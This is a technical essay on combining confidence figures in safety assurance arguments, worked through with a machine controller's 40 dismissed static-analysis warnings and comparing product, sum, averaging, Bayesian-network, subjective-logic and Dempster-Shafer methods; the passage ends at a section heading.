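0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218

The paper treated this product as an approximation that assumes independence, and questioned that assumption because the three activities might share a budget, a team and research findings. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exact here, because the chance that all three succeed is the chance of detection, times the chance of revision given detection, times the chance of removal given both. They read the subclaims as already conditional in this way; the second, for instance, is that a revision will be made within five days of an attack being detected.

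That is right only if the people who supplied the numbers estimated the chance of a timely revision given that detection took less than a day. The second subclaim counts time from detection, even if detection takes a week. A company that detects attacks within a day is probably well organised and quick to revise its argument too, so the right figure may be higher than 81%.

The product also understates confidence in the seven-day claim. If detection takes two days and revision takes three, the first subclaim is false but the system can still be offline on time. However, the claim has a sideclaim that no time passes between the activities, and any doubt about that lowers the result.

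The residual concern about slow monitoring belongs in the first number. The other two are conditional on detection having come in time, so lowering them for slow monitoring too would count the concern more than once.

### Where the residual concern enters

Step 2 of the controller's argument concludes that the code raises no runtime exceptions in its first year of service. Suppose that the assessor has these figures:

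- 0.97 for the evidence, meaning that the code outside the 40 places is free of exceptions, given the analyser's report
- 0.99 for the sideclaim that the analyser covers every kind of runtime exception
- 0.963 for the residual concern, meaning that none of the 40 dismissed warnings has an impact

Bloomfield and Rushby do not work through such a case. The comparison below applies their rules to it, and its conclusion is an inference from their definitions, not part of their published method.

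| Treatment of the concern | Calculation | Confidence in "no runtime exceptions" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 0.97 × 0.99 | 0.960 |
| Multiply it in | 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.963 | 0.925 |
| Add up the doubts | 1 − (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.037) | 0.923 |
| Average it with the evidence | (0.97 + 0.963) / 2 × 0.99 | 0.957 |
| Treat it as diverse support | (1 − 0.03 × 0.037) × 0.99 | 0.989 |

The last row is absurd, because the team's confidence has risen from 0.960 to 0.989 after it admitted that one of its dismissals might be wrong. Even if the team thought the 40 warnings were as likely as not to cause an exception, the same rule would raise its confidence to 0.975. The rule treats "no impact" as an extra reason to believe the claim, one that can make up for gaps in the analyser's proof. But the 40 warnings are the places where the proof failed, and dismissing them correctly is no evidence about the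 rest of the code.

Averaging would raise confidence for any concern with a better figure than the evidence, although it looks more reasonable here because the result falls slightly. A concern at 0.99 would raise confidence from 0.960 to 0.970. If the 40 warnings were certain to cause an exception, averaging would still give a confidence of 0.48 in a claim that was certainly false.

Impact is defined so that the claim can be true only if there is no impact. The concern therefore belongs with the conditions that must all hold, and confidence in the claim cannot exceed 0.963. The 0.989 figure is above that limit. The 0.957 figure is within it, but would require the three doubts to overlap almost completely, because together they would amount to only 4.3% and one of them alone is 3.7%.

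Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work is consistent with this. The inequality in their 2022 report adds the probabilities of residual doubts to get an upper limit on the doubt about a claim. They also say that a step that is not quite deductive must be missing a condition, which is added to the sideclaim or the subclaims as another premise. In step 2, the missing condition is that none of the 40 dismissed warnings causes an exception.

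In other methods too, a concern can only lower confidence. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) describes a language in which assessors write their own rules for combining confidence. A defeater reduces confidence in the claim it challenges, and the software checks every rule against 12 requirements for handling defeaters before it calculates anything. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes another method, which uses a number called leakage, the chance that the parent is false even if all its premises are true. A residual concern fits that description well. With a leakage of 0.037, confidence in the parent could not exceed 0.963 in this method either.

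#### Product or sum

The product and the sum of doubts give 0.925 and 0.923, and a team can use either. The product is exact if the assessor estimated the 0.963 assuming that the other two conditions hold. This is the natural way to estimate it, because someone judging the reviewer's work will usually take for granted that the analyser works as its manual describes. The sum of doubts is safe whatever the assessor assumed about how the three conditions are related, but it becomes too pessimistic when doubts are large or numerous.

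Diemert and Weber list five published arguments with between 7 and 37 residual defeaters each. If each defeater had an independent 1% chance of making the top claim false, multiplying the 99% chances together would give a confidence of at most 0.93 with 7 defeaters and 0.69 with 37.

This resembles the collapse that made Bloomfield and Rushby give up the product for general use, but here the drop in confidence would be justified. Anyone who believes that 37 separate things each have a 1% chance of making a system unsafe should not be very confident that it is safe. If the team finds 0.69 too low, it should ask whether 1% is a fair estimate for each concern and whether each concern would make the top claim false, since many would only affect a claim lower down.

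#### A concern about one line of support

The concern does not always belong to the whole step. Suppose the company also tests the controller, and the tests alone would justify 80% confidence that there will be no runtime exceptions. Analysis and testing now back each other up, so their doubts multiply. The assessor can put the concern about the warnings in either of two places:

- in the line for static analysis, whose confidence is then 0.925, so that the combined figure is 1 − 0.075 × 0.20 = 0.985
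- outside both lines, as a condition on the whole step, which gives (1 − 0.040 × 0.20) × 0.963 = 0.955

The first is right if the tests exercise the 40 places and would catch a fault there as often as anywhere else. The second is right if the tests never reach those places, because testing then provides no evidence about the 40 warnings and 0.963 remains the upper limit.

An assessor might also revise the 0.963 based on the tests. This method is sound, but the revised number then has to go outside both lines, because putting it inside the line for static analysis would count the tests twice.

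### The last step

Step 3 concludes that the controller is safe. Suppose confidence is 0.98 that the controller handles all other hazards and 0.99 that the list of hazards is complete. If every runtime exception made the machine unsafe, the top claim would have a confidence of

0.925 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.897

But the controller has a separate circuit that should cut power to the motors when the program stops. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it fails to do so. Somebody is in danger only if there is an exception and the circuit fails, so the two doubts multiply: 0.075 × 0.01 = 0.00075. Confidence in the top claim is then

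0.99925 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.969

The circuit also changes how much the 40 warnings matter. Without it, ignoring them would raise the top figure by 3.5 percentage points, from 0.897 to 0.932, while with it the figure would change by less than 0.05 points. A team can run this check with a rough guess before deciding whether a residual concern deserves a carefully estimated number.

All of this assumes that the circuit's failures have nothing to do with the reviewer's mistakes.

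### Counting the same doubt twice

A doubt about the reviewer could enter step 2 in four places: the number for the evidence, the sideclaim, the factor k and the residual concern. Each is sensible, and different people may fill them in. Recording the doubt once, as a residual concern, helps only if the other three numbers don't include it.

Suppose the 0.97 for the evidence came from an engineer who allowed 1% for errors in the analyser and 2% for errors by the reviewer. The residual concern covers the reviewer already, so the evidence should have a figure of 0.99. The right result is

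0.99 × 0.99 × 0.963 = 0.944

instead of 0.925. The doubt is 5.6%, and the double counting had raised it to 7.5%. That may look like harmless caution, but it could lead the company to pay for a second review when the money would do more good elsewhere. The remedy is to write beside each number what it leaves out. For the evidence, the entry might be "0.99, assuming that all 40 dismissals are right".

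The same thing can happen between levels. The assessor has already used the 0.963 to calculate confidence in "no runtime exceptions" and should not multiply by it again in step 3. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) formalise this rule for assumptions in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They mark an assumption as "consumed" at the claim where the calculation accounts for it, and it must not then lower confidence in any claim further up.

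### One concern in several branches

A concern can also belong in two branches because it threatens both. It is then wrong to treat it as two independent concerns. Suppose two subclaims each have a confidence of 0.963, and the only thing that could make either false is a single mistake by one reviewer.

| Relation of the subclaims to the parent | If the concern is independent in each branch | If it is the same concern |
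| --- | --- | --- |
| The parent needs both | 0.963 × 0.963 = 0.927 | 0.963 |
| Either is enough | 1 − 0.037 × 0.037 = 0.999 | 0.963 |

The mistake makes the assessor too pessimistic in the first row, but in the second it makes a doubt of 3.7% look like 0.14%. Shared concerns are therefore most dangerous where a team relies on one thing to back up another, which is also where the team is most likely to feel safe.

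The 2022 report gives an example of the first kind. One claim is that a computer's tasks don't interfere with each other in time, and another is that they don't interfere in memory. The same operating system kernel may enforce both. If each claim has a confidence of 0.95 and only a faulty kernel could make either false, the chance that both hold is 0.95, while the product is 0.90. The report says reasonable estimates should lie between the sum of doubts and the product, but with a shared cause the right figure can be higher than both.

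The controller's circuit is an example of the second kind. Suppose the circuit runs its own small program, and the reviewer who dismissed the 40 warnings also dismissed warnings about that program. There is a 2% chance that the reviewer misread the analyser. If so, an exception in the main program has a probability of about 88%. Suppose the circuit would then fail half the time instead of 1% of the time. The doubt about the two together becomes

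0.98 × 0.059 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.88 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0094

where 0.059 is the doubt about exceptions if the reviewer did not misread anything. This is about 12 times the 0.00075 calculated earlier, and nearly all of it comes from the misreading. Confidence in the top claim falls from 0.969 to 0.961. The backup is still worth having, but the company would get much more from it if somebody else had reviewed the circuit's program.

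If a shared concern would defeat every branch completely, the assessor can use a simpler method. The assessor removes the concern from the branches, calculates their combined confidence, and multiplies the result once by the figure for the concern at the step where the branches meet. For two branches that back each other up at 0.95 and 0.90, with a shared concern at 0.963, this gives 0.995 × 0.963 = 0.958. Leaving the concern in both branches would give 0.989.

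Somebody has to notice that the concern is shared, and the argument's diagram may not show this. The diagram shows which claims support which, but two claims on opposite sides can depend on the same person, tool or data set without any line between them. Herd and colleagues observe that measurements of AI systems often rely on the same data or model, which breaks the independence that their combination rules assume. They leave shared sources to future work. A team can at least search its list of residual concerns for any person, tool or data set named more than once.

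### When a step needs a Bayesian network

When a step has too many connections for any of these formulas, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain items with arrows showing which influence which. Each item has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the items that influence it. Software works out how learning about one item changes the probabilities of the others. The calculation behind the 0.963 was in effect a small network, in which one possible misreading influenced many dismissals.

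Their example is the claim that software is correct because it passed its tests. Both the software and the oracle, which decides whether each test result is right, come from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce faulty software and an oracle that passes it. The argument has three subclaims, about the specification (99%), the oracle (92%) and the tests (97%). Averaging them gives 96%, and multiplying them would give 88%. Neither calculation accounts for a specification mistake that the software and the oracle might share.

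Bloomfield and Rushby used the network to estimate how likely incorrect software was to pass. They report a probability of 33%, which they attribute partly to the oracle. Requiring evidence that the specification was testable before testing began reduced the probability to 13%.

The 33% cannot follow from the table as printed. That table gives incorrect software a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one, so the overall figure must lie between 5% and 30%. The stated inputs give about 14%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made the inputs up and that the relationships matter more than the values, so the error does little to weaken their point. But few readers will recalculate a network, so such errors are harder to catch there than in a product of three numbers, which anyone can check.

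This is a good reason to follow their advice and use the simple rules by default, with a network only for steps whose subclaims have complex dependencies. They suggest that drawing the graph should be enough to show whether a step needs a network. For the controller, a misreading that affects only the 40 warnings doesn't require one, because the 0.963 already allows for it. A network is probably needed if the misreading might also affect the restart routine and the circuit's program, each to a different degree.

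If engineers often combine the same two kinds of evidence, such as a particular kind of testing and of static analysis, researchers could develop a theory of which faults each one catches. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer such a specialised theory to a network built for a single argument, although the theory has to be developed first.

Software cannot produce a useful network from the argument alone, because the argument does not record the shared causes. A network that only copies the argument's tree adds work and leaves out the dependencies that were the reason for building it. Diemert and Weber estimate that one method of this type takes about 14 hours for an argument with roughly 350 parts, even with default settings for most steps. Their estimate covers choosing the numbers for each step and each item of evidence, but not finding shared causes, such as one reviewer having signed off both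 the controller and its backup.

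## Checking the top-level figure and using it in a decision

A team can do its arithmetic correctly and still get a confidence figure that nobody should believe. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for such figures in 12 published methods. For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' worked example, then altered it and checked whether the answer still made sense. They kept the inventors' formulas and weights where they could, to avoid the objection that they had misused the method.

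They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for altering. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the finding when they write that all 12 failed, although nobody has shown that the other three work.

### How the methods failed

One method was illustrated with an argument that a system was safe because its two hazards were under control. Graydon and Holloway extended the argument to 21 hazards, and the method gave the top claim a support score of 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then supposed that the proof for one hazard was worthless because somebody had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover. Support for that hazard dropped from 0.80 to 0.05, but support for the top claim fell only to 0.765. In another variant, operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than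 the argument allowed, and support for the top claim was 0.777. All three results lead to acceptance of the system under the method.

Any average over many subclaims can hide a bad one in this way, including the weighted average that Bloomfield and Rushby use for separate situations. With equal weights, 19 subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.905.

Averages can also change when someone splits or merges subclaims. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the team splits the stronger one into 10 smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average becomes 90.9%, although nothing about the system has changed. Graydon and Holloway did the reverse, merging 19 of their 21 hazards into one. They report that support fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards were left. The correct figure is about 0.555, which is still a large drop when only the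 grouping has changed.

The example with the list of hazards failed for a different reason. Confidence in safety stayed at 86.4% when confidence in the list was only 0.1% (Bloomfield and Rushby misprint this as 0.01%). The method used a Bayesian network in which one table gave the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list was incomplete. The method's inventors had called that table "very arbitrary".

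A method that multiplies has the opposite problem. In one variant with 20 hazards, the assessor was certain or very confident that 17 were under control and confident about the other three. The method gave "very low confidence" that the system was safe, the same result it gave for a system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards.

Another method scores a list of hazards with a questionnaire, which includes the question of whether there is information on the competency of the people who wrote the list. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence, whose list could score very highly because that record is information on competency. A poor written justification for a residual concern can pass in the same way if assessors check only that every entry is there.

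### Whether judging soundness first solves the problem

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to both the hidden subclaim and the list of hazards is that their assessors would have rejected the argument as unsound before calculating confidence. Their formula also handles the list better, because it multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

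They call the example with the 10 smaller subclaims contrived, arguing that in practice each part would deserve less confidence than the whole, as when somebody cuts one test campaign into 10 small ones. This holds when the team splits the evidence, because a tenth of the tests supports the same claim less well, but not when it splits the claim itself. "Hazards 1 to 10 are under control" cannot be more likely than "hazard 1 is under control", so each narrower claim deserves at least as much confidence as the broad one. A better answer is to have the 10 parts share the weight of the original subclaim. With a weight of 5% each, they leave the average at 72.5%.

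The reply about soundness works when somebody has honestly written down a low number, but the danger with a residual concern is a number that is too high. Soundness doesn't depend on that number, so the controller's argument is as sound with 0.99 for the 40 warnings as with 0.963. Someone judging soundness would have no reason to object to the higher number, even though it would raise confidence in "no runtime exceptions" from 0.925 to 0.951.

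The threshold for accepting a concern gives some protection, but the same people often use the same evidence to apply the threshold and choose the number. An engineer who never considers that the reviewer might have misread the analyser will accept the concern too easily and then give it too high a number. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply therefore doesn't protect against an overconfident number for a residual concern, so somebody has to check the number itself.

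### From confidence to risk

Before checking whether an error matters, a reviewer needs to know what decision the figure will support. Graydon and Holloway complain that few of the methods come with a decision rule, so a reader cannot tell whether 80% confidence is far too little or more than enough.

The formula that combines the risk when an argument is right with the risk when it is wrong can supply such a rule:

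R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Suppose the top claim is "the code raises no runtime exceptions in its first year of service". Suppose also that the chance of a serious injury in that year is one in a million (10⁻⁶) if the claim is true and one in a thousand (10⁻³) if it is false.

| Treatment of the 40 warnings | P(ok) | Calculation | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 0.960 | 0.960 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.040 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
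| Include them | 0.925 | 0.925 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.075 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Including the concern lowers confidence by only 3.5 percentage points but nearly doubles the risk, from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 13,000. Almost all of the risk comes from cases where the claim is false, so making the controller safer when the claim is true would barely reduce it.

If the company accepts a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, it needs a confidence of at least 0.901, and the controller passes. But the required confidence depends heavily on R(not ok), which is hard to estimate because it describes a system whose assurance argument has failed. If R(not ok) were 1 in 100, the same limit would require a confidence of 0.99. A company that has no good estimate should try several values before it relies on the result.

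A single R(not ok) can also be too crude. Suppose all 40 warnings are in logging code, where an exception is a tenth as dangerous as elsewhere. The other doubts amount to 0.040, and the chance that only the warnings cause trouble is about 0.036, so the risk is roughly

0.925 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.040 × 10⁻³ + 0.036 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁵

This is a legitimate way for severity to affect the decision, because the 0.963 stays a probability.

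The company should set its limit before it sees the figure. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), a team first establishes its criteria for deployment, then assesses challenges and evidence, and only then decides. A company that calculates the figure first can easily persuade itself that the result is acceptable.

According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the older version of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors use probabilistic doubt to find the weak parts of an argument, compare arguments and assess residual risks, but not to make overall decisions. This caution is reasonable because the comparison between the two rows of the table is more reliable than either figure alone. If the 0.97 for the evidence is slightly wrong, both rows shift together, and including the warnings still nearly doubles the risk. A company whose risk is close to its limit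 should therefore not treat the formula's result as final.

### Checks that a reviewer can run

Graydon and Holloway suggest trying their extreme cases on any new method. A reviewer can also try such cases on a single argument, and a spreadsheet is enough for most of the work.

#### Vary each number

The reviewer varies one input at a time across its plausible range to find the value at which the decision changes. In this table, the range for the 40 warnings comes from their written justification, and the other two ranges are invented. The company needs 0.901.

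| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Confidence in the top claim | Decision changes below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence from the analyser | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.906 to 0.934 | 0.945 |
| Sideclaim that the analyser covers every exception | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.995 | 0.915 to 0.929 | 0.964 |
| The 40 warnings | 0.963 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.874 to 0.951 | 0.938 |

The reviewer should spend time on the number for the warnings, because only that number can change the decision by itself. It also helps to restate the critical value of 0.938 in terms people can discuss, since few engineers have an opinion on whether 0.938 is too low. With the other inputs unchanged, it corresponds to a 4.9% chance that the reviewer misread the analyser. The controller passes only narrowly, and one of the three engineers who judged that chance first put it at 5%, slightly above that limit.

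Varying one input at a time can miss combinations that change the result. The controller still passes if only the evidence is set to 0.95 or only the warnings to 0.955, but if both are, confidence is 0.898 and it fails.

#### Remove the concern, then assume the worst

If the reviewer deletes the concern, confidence should rise or stay the same. If confidence falls, somebody has used the concern as support for the claim. Here it rises from 0.925 to 0.960.

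Next, the reviewer sets the concern's number to 0, meaning one of the warnings is certain to cause an exception. Confidence in "no runtime exceptions" should then also be 0. An average fails this check because the other numbers keep it above 0, just as one worthless proof among 21 hazards hardly changed the result.

#### Regroup the parts

Splitting or merging parts should not change the answer. Suppose the reviewer splits the 40 warnings into two groups of 20, with half of the ambiguous warnings in each. Each group has a confidence of 0.977, and multiplying these gives 0.955 instead of 0.963. The result is lower because the calculation now counts the possible misreading twice, as if two people could each have made the mistake independently. A mismatch like this is a reason to look for a shared cause, though it doesn't show which grouping is right.

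#### Ask for the estimate again

The last check is whether the engineers who supplied the numbers would give similar ones again. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students assessed simple arguments on a scale of phrases such as "with high confidence". When the same student assessed the same conclusion again from the same premises, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps. A reviewer can ask the engineers for their estimates again after a few weeks, without showing them the old ones. If the new figures differ from the old by more than the stated range, the range is too narrow.

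### How demanding high confidence is

A company might reasonably want more than 90% confidence, but each further increase is harder to achieve. In the seven-part fragment from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, each component needed about 99.3% confidence for 95% overall, because splitting the permitted 5% doubt equally allows each component only 0.7%. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%.

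*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that these figures apply to independent claims that must all hold. Arguments in which several lines of evidence support the same claim may reach higher confidence. Even so, it says such confidence is likely to be very hard to achieve where people have to judge uncertain future events, and harder still for a complete argument.

The controller has the same difficulty with only three inputs. To reach 95% with the other two unchanged, the number for the warnings would have to rise from 0.963 to 0.989. A clean recheck of five dismissals raises it only to about 0.98, which gives 0.941 overall. Removing the concern would give 0.960 overall. A company that insists on 95% therefore needs a better analysis of the warnings or better evidence elsewhere. It might also be tempted to write 0.99 without doing that work, so a demanding target is a reason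 to check the numbers more strictly.

### What practitioners think of the numbers

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance arguments in industries such as cars, aviation and defence. The participants had worked in system assurance for 16 years on average. The researchers recruited them through their professional networks and asked everyone the same questions. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently, then discussed their disagreements.

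All 19 people relied on review by others, and 12 used defeaters. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and one had a positive one. Some did not trust the methods' results, and some thought a baseless number was worse than none because outsiders might trust it. One imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Ten said the results were hard to interpret, such as whether 0.82 or 0.87 is high enough to deploy a system.

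These objections deserve weight, but they come mostly from people who had not used the methods on real work. Only two participants had, the one with the positive opinion and another whose opinion was unclear. Diemert and colleagues also note that their sample is small and may not represent the profession. The study is therefore better evidence of why people avoid these methods than of whether the methods work.

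Only six participants said they used the results of any confidence assessment, numerical or not, to support a decision to deploy, while fourteen said they used them to communicate with decision-makers and other stakeholders. The 0.925 alone is probably the least useful thing to send these readers. A sentence such as "we pass unless there is more than about a 5% chance that the reviewer misread the analyser" is more useful to a manager because it shows what the decision depends on.

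### Adding experience from service

Once the controller is running, every hour without an exception is further evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point to work by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine confidence from an argument with failure-free operation.

Let p be the confidence, before service, that the code contains no fault that could ever cause an exception. The remaining belief, 1 − p, covers code that fails at some unknown rate. If that rate were very high, the controller would probably have failed already. If it were very low, the next few months would probably pass without trouble too. The conservative calculation assumes the rate in between that gives the worst forecast. If the controller has run for n hours without an exception, and the next n hours are like the last, some calculus gives

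chance of an exception in the next n hours ≤ (1 − √p) / (1 + √p)

For p = 0.95, this is 1.3%. The assessor doesn't need to know the failure rate, only p.

The controller's 0.925 differs from p because it covers only the first year and includes cases where a fault exists but isn't triggered in that time. The probability that all the dismissals are correct is about 0.98 × 0.995⁴⁰ = 0.80. If the other two inputs stay the same, p is about 0.77 and the bound is 6.5%. An assessor who ignored the warnings would use p = 0.96 and get a bound of 1.0%, understating the long-term worst case by a factor of more than six.

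### Choosing what to work on next

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes prioritizing open defeaters by four factors: the effect on confidence in the top claim, the effect on soundness, the probability that the defeater turns out to be right, and the effort of resolving it. For a concern that the team has already accepted, soundness is settled for the time being, and the concern's number already reflects how likely it is to cause trouble, so the team only has to compare the gain in confidence with the effort. The effort and the figure for the sideclaim in this table are invented.

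| Work | Effort | Confidence in the top claim afterwards | Gain per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recheck five dismissals | Half a day | 0.941 | 3.3 points |
| Test whether the analyser covers every exception, raising the sideclaim to 0.998 | 1 day | 0.932 | 0.7 points |
| Resolve all 40 warnings with a more powerful analyser | 20 days | 0.960 | 0.2 points |

The recheck comes first, although the more powerful analyser would remove more doubt in total. The team should then recalculate, because the gains overlap. After a clean recheck, resolving all 40 warnings would add only 1.9 points instead of 3.5.

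The table covers only the case where the work goes well. There is about a 4% chance that the recheck finds a wrong dismissal, and confidence would then fall sharply until someone had reviewed all the warnings again. That risk doesn't justify skipping the recheck, because the fault would be in the code either way and the team has to find it to repair it.

### When to change the number

A number for a residual concern reflects what the team knew when they calculated it. They should recalculate it after any event listed in its justification as a trigger, such as a new version of the analyser. A change in sales is easier to miss. The period for the 40 warnings covers every machine that uses the controller, so if the company sells twice as many machines as planned, the 10% chance that a missed fault causes an exception is too low, even though the code hasn't changed.

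New evidence against a claim can require more than a small correction to its confidence figure. If one of the 40 places raises an exception during the first year, the claim "no runtime exceptions" is false and its confidence is 0. The team then has to reopen the argument and should also doubt the reviewer's other dismissals.

Good news also lowers the doubt, though often by less than people expect. If exceptions arrive at a steady rate, six months without one lower the chance of a misreading from 2% to about 0.7%. The doubt about the remaining six months is then 1.5%. The team would have learned more in half a day by rechecking five dismissals, before anyone was at risk. Six months without a recorded exception are not evidence if the machines do not record exceptions.

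Diemert also includes steps for the time after release, in which the team sets criteria for operation, monitors its belief in the claims and decides how to respond. For the controller, one criterion might be to stop deliveries if confidence falls below 0.901. Agreeing on this in advance matters because stopping deliveries is costly, and the people affected will look for reasons to raise the number instead. A team should therefore change a number only when it has learned something new, and should record what it learned. If the 0.963 becomes 0.98 in the week after the controller misses its target, with no new evidence in the file, the reviewer should restore the old figure.

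## Other ways to record a remaining concern

The figure of 0.963 for the 40 warnings doesn't show whether the missing 0.037 comes from failures that people have seen or from how little they have looked, which a manager would want to know. Several other methods keep this distinction, and some use no numbers. A team can use most of them alongside Bloomfield and Rushby's number.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

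In subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, an assessor gives an opinion about a claim as four numbers:

- belief (b), the support for the claim being true
- disbelief (d), the support for its being false
- uncertainty (u), the share that the assessor commits to neither
- base rate (a), the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence

The first three add up to 1. To get a single probability, the assessor splits the uncertainty according to the base rate:

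probability = b + a × u

For example, the claim that none of the 40 warnings has an impact in the first year might have a belief of 0.90, a disbelief of 0.01, an uncertainty of 0.09 and a base rate of 0.7. Its probability is then 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.963.

An assessor can also calculate an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable cases. Belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as cases accumulate. If a case is a batch of 40 dismissals like this one, very different records give the same 0.963. All three opinions below use a base rate of 0.7.

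| Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Favourable cases | Unfavourable cases | Doubt after ten more favourable cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.877 | 0 | 0.123 | 14 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.6% |
| 0.956 | 0.034 | 0.01 | 191 | 7 | 3.5% |

Someone who saw only 0.963 could not tell whether the team had seen no trouble and mainly needed to look further, as in the first row, or knew that about one batch in 28 causes trouble and needed better reviews, as in the last row.

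Herd and Heinemann (2026) acknowledge in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that ordinary probability can express the same difference. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over the possible values of a probability. With a base rate of 0.5, the 600 rechecked dismissals give 601/602, the same result as the uniform prior. Subjective logic keeps the uncertainty visible next to every claim and adds ready-made rules for combining it. The range of 0.91 to 0.99 in the written justification shows uncertainty in a similar but cruder way.

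The main drawback is the need for a base rate, which by definition does not come from the evidence. Researchers often set it to 0.5. The opinion in the middle row would then give 0.945, and the doubt of 5.5% would exceed the company's 5% limit. A team that could not agree on 0.963 may disagree about the base rate of 0.7 instead.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

Jøsang built on an older theory of evidence by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, which has no base rate. In their theory, an assessor divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and sets of answers. For example, if a camera cannot tell whether a signal is red or yellow, the assessor assigns some of the total to "red or yellow" without splitting it between the two.

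For the 40 warnings, an assessor might put 0.90 on "no impact", 0.01 on "impact" and 0.09 on "either". Belief in "no impact" is then 0.90, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in "impact", is 0.99. The doubt therefore lies between 1% and 10%. This interval fairly represents what the team knows, but it contains the company's limit, so somebody still has to decide how to treat the 0.09 on "either".

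The theory also has a rule for combining sources, Dempster's rule, which assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose a second engineer reads the reviewer's notes and gives the same 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Dempster's rule multiplies the two assessments, discards the 1.8% in which they contradict each other, and rescales the rest. Belief in "no impact" rises to 0.99. If both engineers relied on the same notes, nothing justifies that increase. Subjective logic has an averaging rule for dependent sources, which would leave the belief at 0.90, but the assessor has to know that the sources are dependent.

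Some versions of the theory for safety arguments drop disbelief. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) assumes that the evidence and other starting points of a safety argument cannot be false, so everything short of full confidence becomes uncertainty. This would suit a team that has seen no failures. A team with seven bad batches on record would have to enter them as ignorance, and would lose the distinction between disbelief and ignorance that justifies the theory's extra numbers.

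### Carrying opinions through an argument

Herd and colleagues have worked out how to calculate an opinion about the top claim from opinions about the evidence. Their method attaches an opinion to every claim, assumption and item of evidence, and gives every link between them a rule for calculating one opinion from another. For a link from a premise to a conclusion, the assessor supplies two further opinions about the conclusion, one for if the premise is true and one for if it is false. When a conclusion has several premises, the assessor chooses a rule according to whether all of them must hold, any one is enough, or several sources support the same claim.

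They tried this on a small argument with three items of evidence. Each link had a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise was true, and complete disbelief if the premise was false.

| State of the evidence | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing known about any item | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full belief in every item | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mixed, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

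In the first row, ignorance about the items at the bottom of the argument is carried up as ignorance about the claim at the top. This is an advantage over a single probability. If an assessor entered 0.5 for every unknown item and multiplied, the low result would look like evidence against the system. The second row shows that even perfect evidence cannot make up for imperfect links.

Because these inputs are invented, the results show how the calculation behaves but not whether its answers are right. Disbelief and uncertainty are also easy to confuse. In a further test, Herd and colleagues vary the opinion about an assumption and label one setting "full uncertainty", although its disbelief is 1 and its uncertainty is 0.

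For the controller, subjective logic would not change the final figure. If the assessor joins the three conditions of step 2 with the rule for "all must hold", their probabilities multiply and the result is still 0.925. The team would have more work to do, since each link needs two opinions and each opinion needs three judgments. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of these inputs grows with the argument and that practitioners need help choosing them.

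The extra effort is easier to justify for a system that produces data continuously. Herd and Heinemann simulate a car's traffic cone detector, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests before release. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of only 0.001. They then add uncertainty by hand because they know too little about the quality of the test data. In operation, confidence rises gradually while the detector stays within its limit and drops at once when it does not.

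That drop is deliberately sharper than Bayes' theorem would justify, so that people respond quickly. This makes sense for an alarm, but the lowered figure is no longer the probability that the claim is true, so a company should not put it into the formula for overall risk.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's objection

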